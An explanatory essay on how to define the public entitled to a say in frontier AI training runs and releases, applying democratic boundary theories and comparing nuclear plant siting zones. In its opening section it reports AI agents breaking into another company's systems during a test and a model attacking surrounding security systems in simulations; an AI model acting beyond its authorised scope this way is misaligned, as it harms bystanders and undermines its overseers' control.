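# Identifying the affected public for frontier AI training runs and model releases

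## What is being decided, and who might be asked

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, but some of the risks reach people who have never dealt with those companies. The affected public of a decision is the people whose exposure to its risks gives them a claim to a say in it. For a nuclear reactor or waste store, officials can start with the host community, which is the town or district where the facility stands, and a zone around the site. A frontier model has no such zone. The people it puts at risk might be the neighbours of a data centre, the citizens of one country or everyone alive, and each answer would give different people a say in the decision.

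### From training run to release

A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce a model or add to its abilities. A model release makes the model available outside the developer, whether to selected customers, to the public, or as open weights that anyone can download and run.

Developers can stop both training runs and releases, and have recently done so. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back one large run until 28 August. It later withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not stay well enough within its authorised scope. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior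 Release* (2026). If a company can hold a run for two weeks to harden its network, the pace of the work does not absolutely prevent it from first seeking consent from people outside the company.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the path from training run to widest release into three stages: research, where models are trained and tested in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. External deployment also comes in steps, from limited access for selected partners to general access for ordinary customers. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted partners, such as technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. The steps can overlap within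 one model. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general release in September 2026 but kept its advanced cybersecurity functions for a group of testers.

The last decision is whether to release the model's weights openly. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the filters, ban a customer or switch the model off, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have already copied. Anyone with a claim to be asked about an open-weights release therefore has to be asked before the release, and anyone whom the training itself endangers has to be asked before the run begins.

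### How a model can harm people far from its developer

A model can cause harm before it is released. Hugging Face was a bystander with an internet connection, not a customer, in the test that went wrong. OpenAI accepts that a model may take unauthorised actions during internal development as well as after deployment. To check for this, it turned the hardest tasks from that test into simulations in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. The simulations were OpenAI's own, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran without the safeguards in customers' versions, so the figures are a poor guide to how often such an accident would happen in ordinary use. They do show that the behaviour was not confined to the July incident.

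Theft can put a model outside its developer's control even if the developer never meant to release it. A trained model is a file of numbers, and a thief who copies the file can use the model without the developer's monitoring or access limits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires security controls while a sufficiently capable model is still in development.

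In cases of misuse, someone with access to a model uses it to cause harm. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to the framework, a model able to help an expert create a novel pathogen could contribute to millions of deaths. In cybersecurity, a model at the top level, Critical, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The victims would be the people who depend on those systems, in any country.

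Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. OpenAI's framework addresses this risk with a threshold for AI self-improvement. If AI did the research that produces the next AI, and a generation of progress took about four weeks, new dangers might emerge faster than the company's overseers could identify them. The threshold concerns what happens inside the laboratory, so a rule that governed only releases would not cover it.

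Unlike the other harms, economic and political change can follow from a model that works exactly as intended. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists two such possibilities: the concentration of power, and "gradual disempowerment", in which most people lose influence as AI systems take over what people used to do. Such harms fit badly into a company's safety rules. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can measure the relevant capability, and it counts severe harm in casualties and dollars, which don't capture a shift in who holds political power. A developer could therefore meet all its own thresholds and still leave a large part of the public with a grievance.

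### Local risk and diffuse risk

*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, describes the higher utility costs, water stress and environmental damage that trouble people living near data centres. These burdens lessen with distance, and the people who bear them can usually say so. But there is no obvious reason why a family living beside a data centre should be more likely than a family on another continent to fall victim to a pathogen that someone designed with the help of the model inside.

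A diffuse risk is one that falls on very many people, with no place or group clearly most exposed. Suppose an accident would kill 8,000 people. If they are the whole population of one town, its residents will fill any hearing about the risk. If the same number of deaths is spread at random over the world's roughly 8 billion people, each person's chance of being killed is one in a million. Hardly anyone then has enough at stake to attend a hearing, or to show the particular injury that courts usually require before they hear a case.

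Diffuse harm can still affect some people more than others. A hospital on old software would fare worse in a wave of cyberattacks than a bank with a large security team. But there is no way to list the victims beforehand.

IHRB treats disputes over data centres and unease about frontier models as two forms of one failure of governance. It is right that both complaints are about a few companies making decisions that many people have to live with. Its framing is less helpful for finding a remedy, because a developer can reach an agreement with a town council about a data centre but has nobody to negotiate with about a diffuse risk until someone has said who the public is.

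### Who decides now

The developer makes most of the decisions about training and releasing a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Under the framework OpenAI wrote in 2025, an internal group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The framework called for OpenAI to halt development of any model at the Critical cyber level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach that level. In the same statement it judged its safeguards sufficient for release and said that access for advanced cyber work would go first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue. Two days later it released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview*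 (2026) calls the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Requiring documentation does not settle who should judge it, and OpenAI's November account still leaves oversight with the same advisory group and a board committee.

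The US government has sometimes influenced model releases. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Later that month OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report in The Information that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Although the government only made a request, this gave US officials something close to a veto and gave people in other countries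 no part in the decision.

The main public commitment since then is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia; others, among them Microsoft's chief executive, attended without signing, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. Each signatory undertook to:

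- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works;
- engage an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

No court can enforce the accord. It names no common auditor and sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves". The idea may have come from one of the companies it covers. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, cited an unnamed source who said that Meta's chief executive began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before. The best argument for taking the accord seriously comes from the law firm Arnold & Porter, whose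 *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can come to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for firms that did not sign.

In November OpenAI named four outside evaluators, partly to meet its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. Each company would have its internal team and external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and its board committee should aim to have met by the January date. These steps make the promises easier to check. The auditors are to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company alone still decides whether to start a training run or release a model.

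### Four kinds of say

People who call for the public to "have a say" may want it to be informed, consulted, compensated or asked for consent, and a developer can do one of these while appearing to do another.

Information means that people learn what a developer plans and what might go wrong. OpenAI's statement on Astra, two days before release, is an example. Even this much is not guaranteed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US government was withholding its rules for frontier models from the public.

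Consultation means hearing people's views without being bound by them. The federal "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October will reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That outreach does not oblige the government to follow what it hears. Similarly, IHRB found that residents near data centres often say companies consulted them and then carried on.

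Compensation makes up for a burden. IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer makes enforceable promises on matters such as environmental protection and local jobs. A town with bargaining power can get a good deal from such an agreement. But compensation requires knowing whom to pay and being able to put a price on their loss, so it suits noise and water problems far better than a pandemic. A town can also receive compensation without ever having been free to refuse the project.

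Of the four, only a consent right lets its holder stop a decision by refusing it.

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale that helps distinguish consultation from consent. At level 0, the company or government decides alone. At level 1, a democratic process informs the decision, but the authority interprets the result as it likes. At level 2, the process produces a finished rule that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance. From level 3 up, the public's decision is binding. At level 4, set conditions trigger such decisions automatically, and at level 5 the democratic system also governs when and how they happen. Telling people about a release without consulting them leaves the decision at level 0. The scale does not cover compensation, which can be paid at any level. A binding vote at level 3 is consent only in a collective sense, because the people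 on the losing side refused and are still bound by the result.

One of Ovadya and colleagues' examples, which is at level 1, shows how far practice is from the top of the scale. Anthropic had a roughly representative sample of the US public propose and rate principles for an AI system. It trained a research model on those principles and used one clause in training a model that it deployed. The scale does not grade the choice of "constituent population", the people from whom participants are drawn, which Ovadya and colleagues assume the organiser specifies at the start. Anthropic chose Americans, although people in many other countries use its models.

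### The candidates

Host towns have the clearest boundary and the most visible burdens, but those burdens come mostly from the data center rather than the model. National governments can bind developers on their own soil, but a model's harms can cross any border. All living people are the widest public that anyone could ask, and the one campaigners mean when they demand humanity's consent before anyone builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks). Users deal with the model directly and can stop using it, but that doesn't protect people harmed by other users. Nobody can ask future people, though they would inherit any irreversible effects.

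IHRB would add the workers in the data supply chain, and it wants companies to treat everyone whose life and interests AI materially affects as a rights-holder. This is close to the all-affected principle in democratic theory, the rule that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

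## Rules for deciding who is included

Before a town, a nation or the world can vote on whether to accept a training run, someone has to decide who gets a vote. Frederick Whelan, an American political theorist, named this the boundary problem in 1983. Theorists have since proposed several rules for deciding who is included. Most of them pick out roughly the same people when a decision has only local effects, but the rules give very different answers when a risk is spread over the whole world.

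### Why a vote cannot choose the voters

When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only people living in the city could vote. Many argued that commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too. Suppose the city had tried to settle that complaint with a second referendum, on whether commuters may vote. The organisers would first have had to decide whether commuters could vote in that one, and either choice would have assumed an answer to the question on the ballot. A third referendum, on who may vote in the second, would raise the same problem, and so would every referendum after it.

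Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018), the source of the Stockholm case, also quotes Whelan's conclusion that "democratic theory cannot itself provide any solution" to disputes about boundaries. Arrhenius thinks this is too pessimistic. He distinguishes democracy as a decision-making method from democracy as an ideal that the method serves, such as a fair distribution of power. A voting method cannot determine who should vote, but the reasons for adopting it might. For example, someone who favours voting because it makes people better off should give the vote to whichever group would use it to achieve that.

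Arrhenius is right that people can logically settle who should vote by argument, even though settling it by ballot would take an endless series of referendums. In practice, people also disagree about the ideal, so any company, government or international body that drew up an electorate for a frontier training run would be applying a principle that the electorate had not yet had a chance to approve.

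### Everyone affected

The all-affected principle is the most popular rule for deciding who is included. *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray's introduction to a 2024 volume of essays, traces it to a maxim in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Justinian's maxim requires each person's consent, whereas Dahl's version gives each person a voice or a vote but allows decisions they oppose.

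Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could have results that seem absurd. Two residents of one city might vote together on schools and separately on zoning. People who paid more tax might claim more votes. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because US politics affected them so much. Fung and Gray suggest that these supposed absurdities may now be advantages, since trade, pollution and climate change cross the borders that limit electorates.

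Dahl's wording covers only governments. Most contributors to Fung and Gray's volume extend the principle to companies, charities and individuals, and the editors illustrate this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get milder weather and others get worse storms, and neither Texas nor the US government stops him. Under the extended principle, everyone in the world should have a say in his project. A frontier AI developer is in a similar position. Under Dahl's wording, people abroad could claim a say in whether the US government permits a training run, but not in the developer's own choice to start it.

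Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), followed the principle to its limit. With a training run as the example, his argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that only the people whom a decision actually affects may take part in it.
2. Whom it affects depends on the outcome. If the group cancels the run, the run endangers nobody. If the group approves it, the run may endanger people on every continent.
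3. The outcome depends on who takes part. The developer's engineers might approve a run that a group of hospital managers would cancel.
4. Nobody can therefore list the people actually affected until the group has decided, and by then it is too late to invite them.
5. To avoid this circle, the organiser has to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. The list of options also depends on who drew it up, so people whom other possible options would affect have a claim as well.
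6. Some option on some agenda might affect almost anyone, so the group tends towards everyone everywhere.

Goodin accepts the conclusion that, as Fung and Gray summarise it, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. He thinks including too many people may do no harm, because those with nothing at stake can abstain or vote at random without changing the result. This is optimistic, because some of them might vote out of national loyalty or dislike of the company, and those votes would not cancel out as random votes would.

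The argument depends on the move from "actually" to "possibly" in the fifth step. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, mention a middle option, which is to include people whom the decision would probably affect. This would keep the electorate smaller, but someone would have to estimate the probabilities. With frontier AI, experts disagree about those probabilities and the developer holds much of the evidence, so this option could give the developer a large role in choosing its own electorate.

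A more basic objection is that having a stake in a decision does not always entitle a person to help make it. David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, makes this objection in his contribution to *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022). Candidates for a job have a great deal at stake in the appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Likewise, the employees of a firm bidding for a government contract should not help to award it. Miller argues that such people can instead demand that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration. Defenders of the all-affected principle can reply that a candidate does influence the committee, by presenting credentials. Miller answers that this stretches "influence" so far that it no longer means taking part in the decision.

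Miller's examples work because the selection committee is supposed to be impartial, whereas a developer deciding whether to release its own product stands to profit from releasing it. If the people at risk are owed only consideration, and the developer is the one who considers their interests, they get little more than they have now. Miller's argument gives good reason to doubt that everyone affected needs a vote, but it does little to justify leaving the decision with an interested party.

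The principle also lets in some people whose inclusion is questionable. In technology design, a common definition of "stakeholder" covers anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) points out that this would bring the owners of for-profit prisons into the design process. A criminal who hopes to use a model for fraud likewise has a real interest in its release. Arrhenius's version of the principle could exclude such claims, because it covers only people affected in a relevant way. He gives the example of someone whose well-being suffers because a neighbour reads lewd books, but who should still have no power over what the neighbour reads. However, deciding which effects are relevant takes a further moral judgement, which the principle does not supply.

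### Everyone bound

The all-subjected principle is the rule that everyone bound by a decision should have a say in it. The usual justification, given by Miller, is that a government backs its laws with force, and those laws open some options and close others. Anyone who lives under them is therefore at risk of domination, and a vote offers some protection. Vuko Andrić, another contributor to Bowman's collection, argues that if democracy is self-government, the people subject to a decision should be the ones entitled to take part in it.

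Supporters often prefer this rule because it seems to keep electorates close to their present size, but whether it does depends on what "bound" means. States claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism, wherever they do it. Arrhenius goes further and argues that, on a natural reading, South African law already binds everyone in the world, because even someone who has never been there could face prosecution if they went and broke its laws. Miller replies that a purely hypothetical liability does not shape anyone's life, and that people have a claim to a vote only if being subject to the law shapes their lives. If a state's laws apply too widely abroad, he would rather the state withdrew them than gave the vote to the foreigners they cover.

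Miller has a good answer to the charge that the all-subjected principle includes too many people. The charge that it includes too few is harder to answer, because a decision can kill people it does not bind. Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen, all of which lies within 40 kilometres of the site. Arrhenius notes that Danes had hardly any democratic influence over the choice of location, although they would arguably have carried most of the burden of a serious accident. Swedish law did not bind them, so under the all-subjected principle they had no claim to a say.

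*Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) proposes treating the all-subjected principle as a special case of the all-affected one. Being bound by a law is then one way to be affected by a decision, and exposure to fallout can be another. This deals with the Danish case but gives up the clearly defined electorate that made the all-subjected principle attractive.

### Neighbours and fellow citizens

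Almost all real electorates follow neither principle exactly and consist mainly of people who live in the same place. In Bowman's collection, Goodin rejects this arrangement, known as the proximity principle, but first sets out the best case he can find for it. The argument is that people who live close together tend to deal with each other more often, with greater certainty and over a wider range of matters than people who live far apart, and to affect each other more deeply. What one neighbour does matters to the others, so all of them can gain by deciding some things jointly. Agreeing on standing rules is also easier than bargaining over each dispute separately, much as a firm may find it cheaper to employ workers than to hire them by the day.

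Goodin's example of a place where proximity worked as a rule for inclusion is Graubünden, a Swiss canton that was an independent republic in the seventeenth century. Mountains isolated it so thoroughly that hardly anyone outside was affected by its decisions or bound by its laws. The same people would have had the vote under proximity, the all-affected principle or the all-subjected principle. Goodin argues that nearness mattered only as a proxy for the frequency, range, depth and certainty of people's dealings with each other. People now have such dealings across great distances, so the reasons for giving neighbours a vote also apply to some people far away.

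Goodin accepts that proximity still works for many purposes. He would leave local matters to local voters and add a higher tier of government, with limited powers, for matters that cross borders.

Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that the state should mark the limits of the group that decides. Miller often reaches a similar conclusion, but he first restates the problem. He thinks theorists have concentrated too much on the constituency, the people who take part. They also need to settle the domain, which is where and to whom the decisions apply, and the scope, which is the range of issues the group may decide. For example, Oxford City Council can decide on rubbish collection in Oxford but not on health services, and this limit is not undemocratic. If a group's decisions affect outsiders, possible remedies are to let the outsiders vote, shrink the domain,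 or remove the issue from the group's scope.

To choose between these remedies, Miller asks which arrangement would make democracy work well. His first criterion is political equality. A stable group that decides many issues over the years comes closer to equality, because people who lose one vote can expect to win others. The all-affected principle seems to require a new electorate for each decision, and a minority in a single vote usually just loses. His second criterion is solidarity, which makes people more willing to obey decisions they dislike and less willing to impose unbearable ones on each other. Existing states often meet both criteria reasonably well.

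Arrhenius gives an example of what can go wrong when the electorate is limited to fellow citizens. The US government plans a nuclear test and holds a referendum on where to carry it out. At one site the fallout would kill Americans, and at the other, next to the border, it would kill Mexicans. Americans vote for the border site. If the state's boundary determines who may vote, nobody has democratic grounds for complaint. Miller can answer that no electorate should be allowed to make such a choice. This seems correct, but it leaves the protection of Mexicans to whoever decides what Americans may vote on, and Mexicans have no guaranteed part in that decision either.

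### A say in proportion to stakes

All the rules so far sort people into those with a say and those without. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), instead propose that each person's power over a decision be proportional to their stake in it. People with nothing at stake get no power. When stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election, the rule reduces to one person, one vote.

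They offer three arguments for giving people more power over a decision the more they have at stake in it. First, they argue that this shows more respect for people with a lot to lose than a rule that lets those who are barely affected outvote them. Second, it gives people more control over their own lives, because they have the most power where they have the most at stake. Third, it leads to better results, a claim they support with a theorem.

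The theorem concerns a choice between two options, x and y. Let I(x) stand for how well a person's interests fare under x. Let f be a function that counts a gain to someone badly off for more than the same gain to someone well off. Each person's vote then has the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|,

which is the size of the difference that the choice makes to that person. Suppose everyone votes for whichever option serves their interests better. The votes for x then add up to the total gains of the people who do better under x, and the votes for y add up to the total losses of the people who do worse. So x wins exactly when the gains are larger than the losses. This also rules out the voting cycles that can trouble ordinary majorities, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

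Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject the objection that anyone who could measure stakes so precisely would already know the best option and could skip the vote. They reply that stakes show how much a person has to gain or lose but not which option that person prefers. An official may know that a new road matters greatly to the people along its route without knowing whether they want it. This argument depends on the official knowing at least roughly how large the stakes are, and with frontier AI people disagree about that too.

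Goodin also warns that people have every reason to exaggerate if organisers ask how much they have at stake. He prefers one person, one vote in a body that handles many issues, because differences in people's stakes may even out from one issue to another. But he accepts that this would not work for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board, where votes would have to depend on stakes somehow. An assembly that decided only on frontier training runs would also have a single purpose.

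Stakes also need a definition. A developer's shareholders could gain billions from a release, so a rule that measured stakes in money would give them control of the decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey avoid this by measuring how much a decision affects a person's flourishing, in line with a theory of social justice. But people would have to agree on such a theory before anyone could work out the votes.

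### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a project in a town of 10,000 people gives each resident a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying because of it, and each of the 8 billion people elsewhere a 1 in a million chance. Multiplying the number of people by the chance of death gives 10 expected deaths in the town and 8,000 elsewhere. This calculation covers only the risk of death and leaves out benefits.

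| Rule | Who decides | The town's position |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | The 10,000 townspeople | Decides alone |
| The existing state | Citizens of the country, including the town | Depends on the size of the country |
| All-subjected | Nobody, unless the project imposes a rule that people must obey | No say on account of the risk |
| Miller's approach | Whichever unit would decide most fairly over time | Depends on the unit |
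| All-affected, one vote each | All 8,000,010,000 people | Outnumbered 800,000 to 1 |
| In proportion to stakes | The same people, with weighted votes | Outweighed 800 to 1 |

In the last row, each townsperson gets 1,000 votes for every one that an outsider gets, because a townsperson's risk is 1,000 times as large. The town therefore has 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million votes, and the rest of the world has 8 billion, or 800 times as many. The expected deaths have the same ratio, 8,000 to 10, because a group's votes and its expected deaths are both proportional to its population multiplied by the risk to each member.

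So a rule designed to protect the people with the most at stake does very little for the town. If every townsperson voted against the project, the rest of the world could still approve it with a majority of 50.07%. Each townsperson would need 800,000 votes for the town to balance the rest of the world. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's function f could in principle be steep enough to give them that many, since it can favour the worst-off to any finite degree. But the outcome of the vote would then depend on how steep someone chose to make it.

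Some versions of the all-affected principle give equal votes to everyone whose interests are affected beyond a certain threshold. If the threshold were a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the town would decide alone, although it accounts for only 10 of the 8,010 expected deaths. The other 8,000 deaths would not count because each outsider's risk is below the threshold.

Expected deaths also don't show whether people would die separately or all at once. A 1 in a million chance of death for each outsider could mean that about 8,000 people will die in scattered places, or that there is a 1 in a million chance that everybody will die together. The individual risks and weights are the same in both cases, but many people would want a different procedure for the second, because there might be nobody left to compensate or to learn from the mistake.

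### When a training run binds no one

Read literally, the all-subjected principle gives outsiders no say in a training run, because a developer that starts one does not order anyone outside the company to do anything. Outsiders might have a say in a law about training runs, but the principle doesn't help much in deciding which ones. On Miller's narrow reading, the law subjects only those whose lives it actually shapes, such as the developers who have to obey it. On Arrhenius's wide reading, it binds everyone on Earth, since anyone could travel to the country and break it. Neither reading makes inclusion depend on whether the run might harm someone.

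The reason for the all-subjected principle may apply even where its wording does not. Miller defends votes as a protection against domination, and people could lose much of their independence through gradual disempowerment by AI systems without anyone passing a law. A defender of the principle would then have to count a training run as a way of binding people, or else accept the all-affected principle as a supplement.

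For a training run that could lead to a pandemic or a loss of control, the all-affected principle suggests including all living people and people not yet born. It doesn't settle whether they should have a right to consent or a weaker kind of say, or whether a whole population can consent to a risk at all. Fung and Gray count many things as influence, from votes and protest marches to a duty on decision-makers to review the effects of their actions. A developer could meet the weakest of these by publishing a risk assessment.

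The principle also works badly when many decisions together cause harm. Clarissa Hayward makes this criticism in *Autonomy, Affectedness, and Associations* (Fung and Gray, 2024), a part of the same volume. Her example is a 1974 ruling in which the US Supreme Court stopped a plan to desegregate schools across Detroit and its suburbs. The court would allow a remedy across district lines only if decisions in one district had caused segregation in another, or if officials had drawn the lines in order to segregate. Hayward argues that much of the segregation came from mortgage rules, zoning and thousands of house purchases, so it often couldn't be traced to a single decision. Competition between AI developers could cause harm in the same way. Each company may be right that its next run adds little to the total risk, even though all the runs together add a great deal. If so, people have a stronger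 claim to a say in the rules for all frontier runs than in any single run.

A proximity rule would include the residents of the host town, which suits local burdens but not diffuse risks. Goodin's four measures of interaction, intended as an improvement, also fit diffuse risks poorly. Someone who dies in an AI-assisted pandemic may have had no earlier dealings with the developer. Their one interaction with it would be rare, narrow and unlikely, but would matter more than any other in their life. Goodin leaves open how far that depth can make up for a lack of the other three measures. If it cannot, his test would exclude the people with the most serious complaint.

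If votes were proportional to stakes, everyone would take part, but the size of each person's vote would change at each stage of a model's development, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem requires stakes to be measured separately for every pair of options. A hospital that runs on old software may have little at stake in whether a developer continues testing a model in a sealed-off environment, but a great deal in whether the developer then releases the model's weights openly. This is an advantage in principle, since the people with the most to lose from each step would have the most power over it. But someone would have to estimate the risk to 8 billion people before every step, and much of the evidence would come from the developer.

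Miller's approach is the easiest to put into practice. Governments could limit what developers may decide alone, for example by forbidding runs above a certain level of danger without outside approval. This would not require a world electorate. States could negotiate common limits, and Miller accepts that such rules can be legitimate without direct democratic control. The drawback is that most people would depend on their governments to represent them. People with weak or undemocratic governments could face the same risk as everyone else but have almost no part in setting the limits.

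## Nuclear plants: how a bounded affected public is drawn

Officials who license nuclear reactors start by estimating how much radiation an accident could release and how far a dangerous dose could travel. They can then draw that distance as a line on a map. In the United States, people inside the line get warnings, instructions and evacuation plans. Whether they also get a say in the decision depends mostly on whether they live in the town, county or state where the plant stands.

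### From a dose to a distance

US rules set three distances around a reactor. The exclusion area is the land immediately around it, where the operator controls access. The low population zone lies beyond that and must have few enough residents that the authorities could evacuate or otherwise protect them in a serious accident, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The third distance is from the reactor to the nearest densely populated centre of more than about 25,000 people.

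For plants whose owners applied before 1997, the method is in *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The company that wants the licence does the calculation. It assumes that the reactor core releases radioactive material, then works out how much would leak from the containment building and how the local weather would carry it. The distances follow from three tests:

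- A person standing anywhere on the edge of the exclusion area for the first two hours must not receive more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid from radioactive iodine.
- A person on the outer edge of the low population zone must stay within the same doses for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass.
- The population centre must be at least one and one-third times as far from the reactor as the outer edge of the low population zone.

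A rem is a unit of radiation dose. The average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, so 25 rem is roughly 80 years' worth. If a company calculates that the low population zone extends 3 miles from the reactor, the nearest large town must be at least 4 miles away.

The eCFR's *Non-seismic siting criteria*, which cover later power plants, keep the three distances and the ratio of one and one-third. Newer licensing rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Population-related considerations*, also keep the distances and use a single limit of 25 rem for the total dose. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* (2012) describes that figure as a reference value for judging sites against very unlikely accidents, not as an acceptable dose for the public. Where a person would receive 25 rem is a matter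 of physics, but someone had to choose that figure, and a lower one would have moved the boundaries outwards.

Under the siting rules, political boundaries "are not controlling", so where a city's suburbs extend past its official limits, the distance is measured to the edge of the suburbs. For very large cities, the rules may require a greater distance because of the total dose to the population, whereas the other tests consider one hypothetical person at the worst spot.

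The rules also set no maximum number of residents for the low population zone. According to the definitions that CustomsMobile reproduces, the acceptable number depends on factors such as the roads, advance planning and where people live within the zone. The rules generally favor sparsely populated areas for plants. This makes the affected public smaller before anyone consults it, which saves lives if an accident happens but also places the risk on rural people, who have fewer votes.

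### Planning for 10 miles and 50 miles

Emergency planning uses two larger circles around the plant. The eCFR's *Emergency plans* sets the radius of the first at about 10 miles (16 kilometres). The main danger inside it comes from the passing radioactive cloud, and planners prepare to evacuate people, keep them indoors or give them potassium iodide, which helps protect the thyroid. The second circle has a radius of about 50 miles (80 kilometres) and 25 times the area. Plans there focus on keeping contaminated food and water away from people.

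A typical map from the NRC has rings at 2, 5 and 10 miles, cut into lettered wedges so that officials can tell which of 24 numbered municipalities lie in the path of a plume. Planners can adjust the shape of the zones to fit roads and terrain. They can also fit the zones to the borders of local jurisdictions, which the siting rules do not do. Following those borders makes sense because county and town officials would have to carry out much of an evacuation.

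Residents of the 10-mile zone get regular information about how the authorities will alert them and what they should do first, but they have no right to refuse the plant. Their local governments can't block it by refusing to help plan for an accident, either. The NRC can still license a plant if the operator shows that the refusal is the reason its plans fall short, that it made a sustained effort to win the officials' cooperation, and that its own plan would adequately protect the public. The NRC may also presume that local officials would generally follow the operator's plan in a real emergency. Most sheriffs and fire chiefs probably would, but this presumption weakens their power to object beforehand.

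### Zones that shrink

The 10-mile radius comes from 1978 guidance intended for large reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning*. Research reactors have long had much smaller zones. For those producing up to 50 megawatts of heat, the guidance puts the zone's edge between the operating area and 800 metres beyond it.

The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) extended this idea to small commercial reactors and to designs that use coolants other than ordinary water. The NRC reasoned that an accident at such a plant would tend to develop more slowly and release less radioactive material. The owner can therefore calculate the zone instead of accepting a 10-mile circle. The zone must cover the area where a member of the public would receive more than 10 millisieverts (1 rem) in the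 96 hours after a release, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The rule took effect in December 2023 and excludes water-cooled reactors licensed to produce more than 1,000 megawatts of heat.

For some reactor designs, the calculated zone may end at the site boundary. World Nuclear News reports that regulators approved a method that could allow this for a small reactor from the American company NuScale. Under the eCFR's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors, and non-power production*, the owner of such a plant no longer has to estimate how long an evacuation would take or describe how it will inform neighbours about emergency plans. It must still be able to inform the public during an accident and have a plan for contaminated food and water.

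If the calculation is correct, the neighbours lose little. The rule gives companies a reason to design safer reactors, but also to estimate the risk as low as the NRC will accept. An AI developer would have both incentives under any rule that let it consult fewer people when it judged a model less dangerous.

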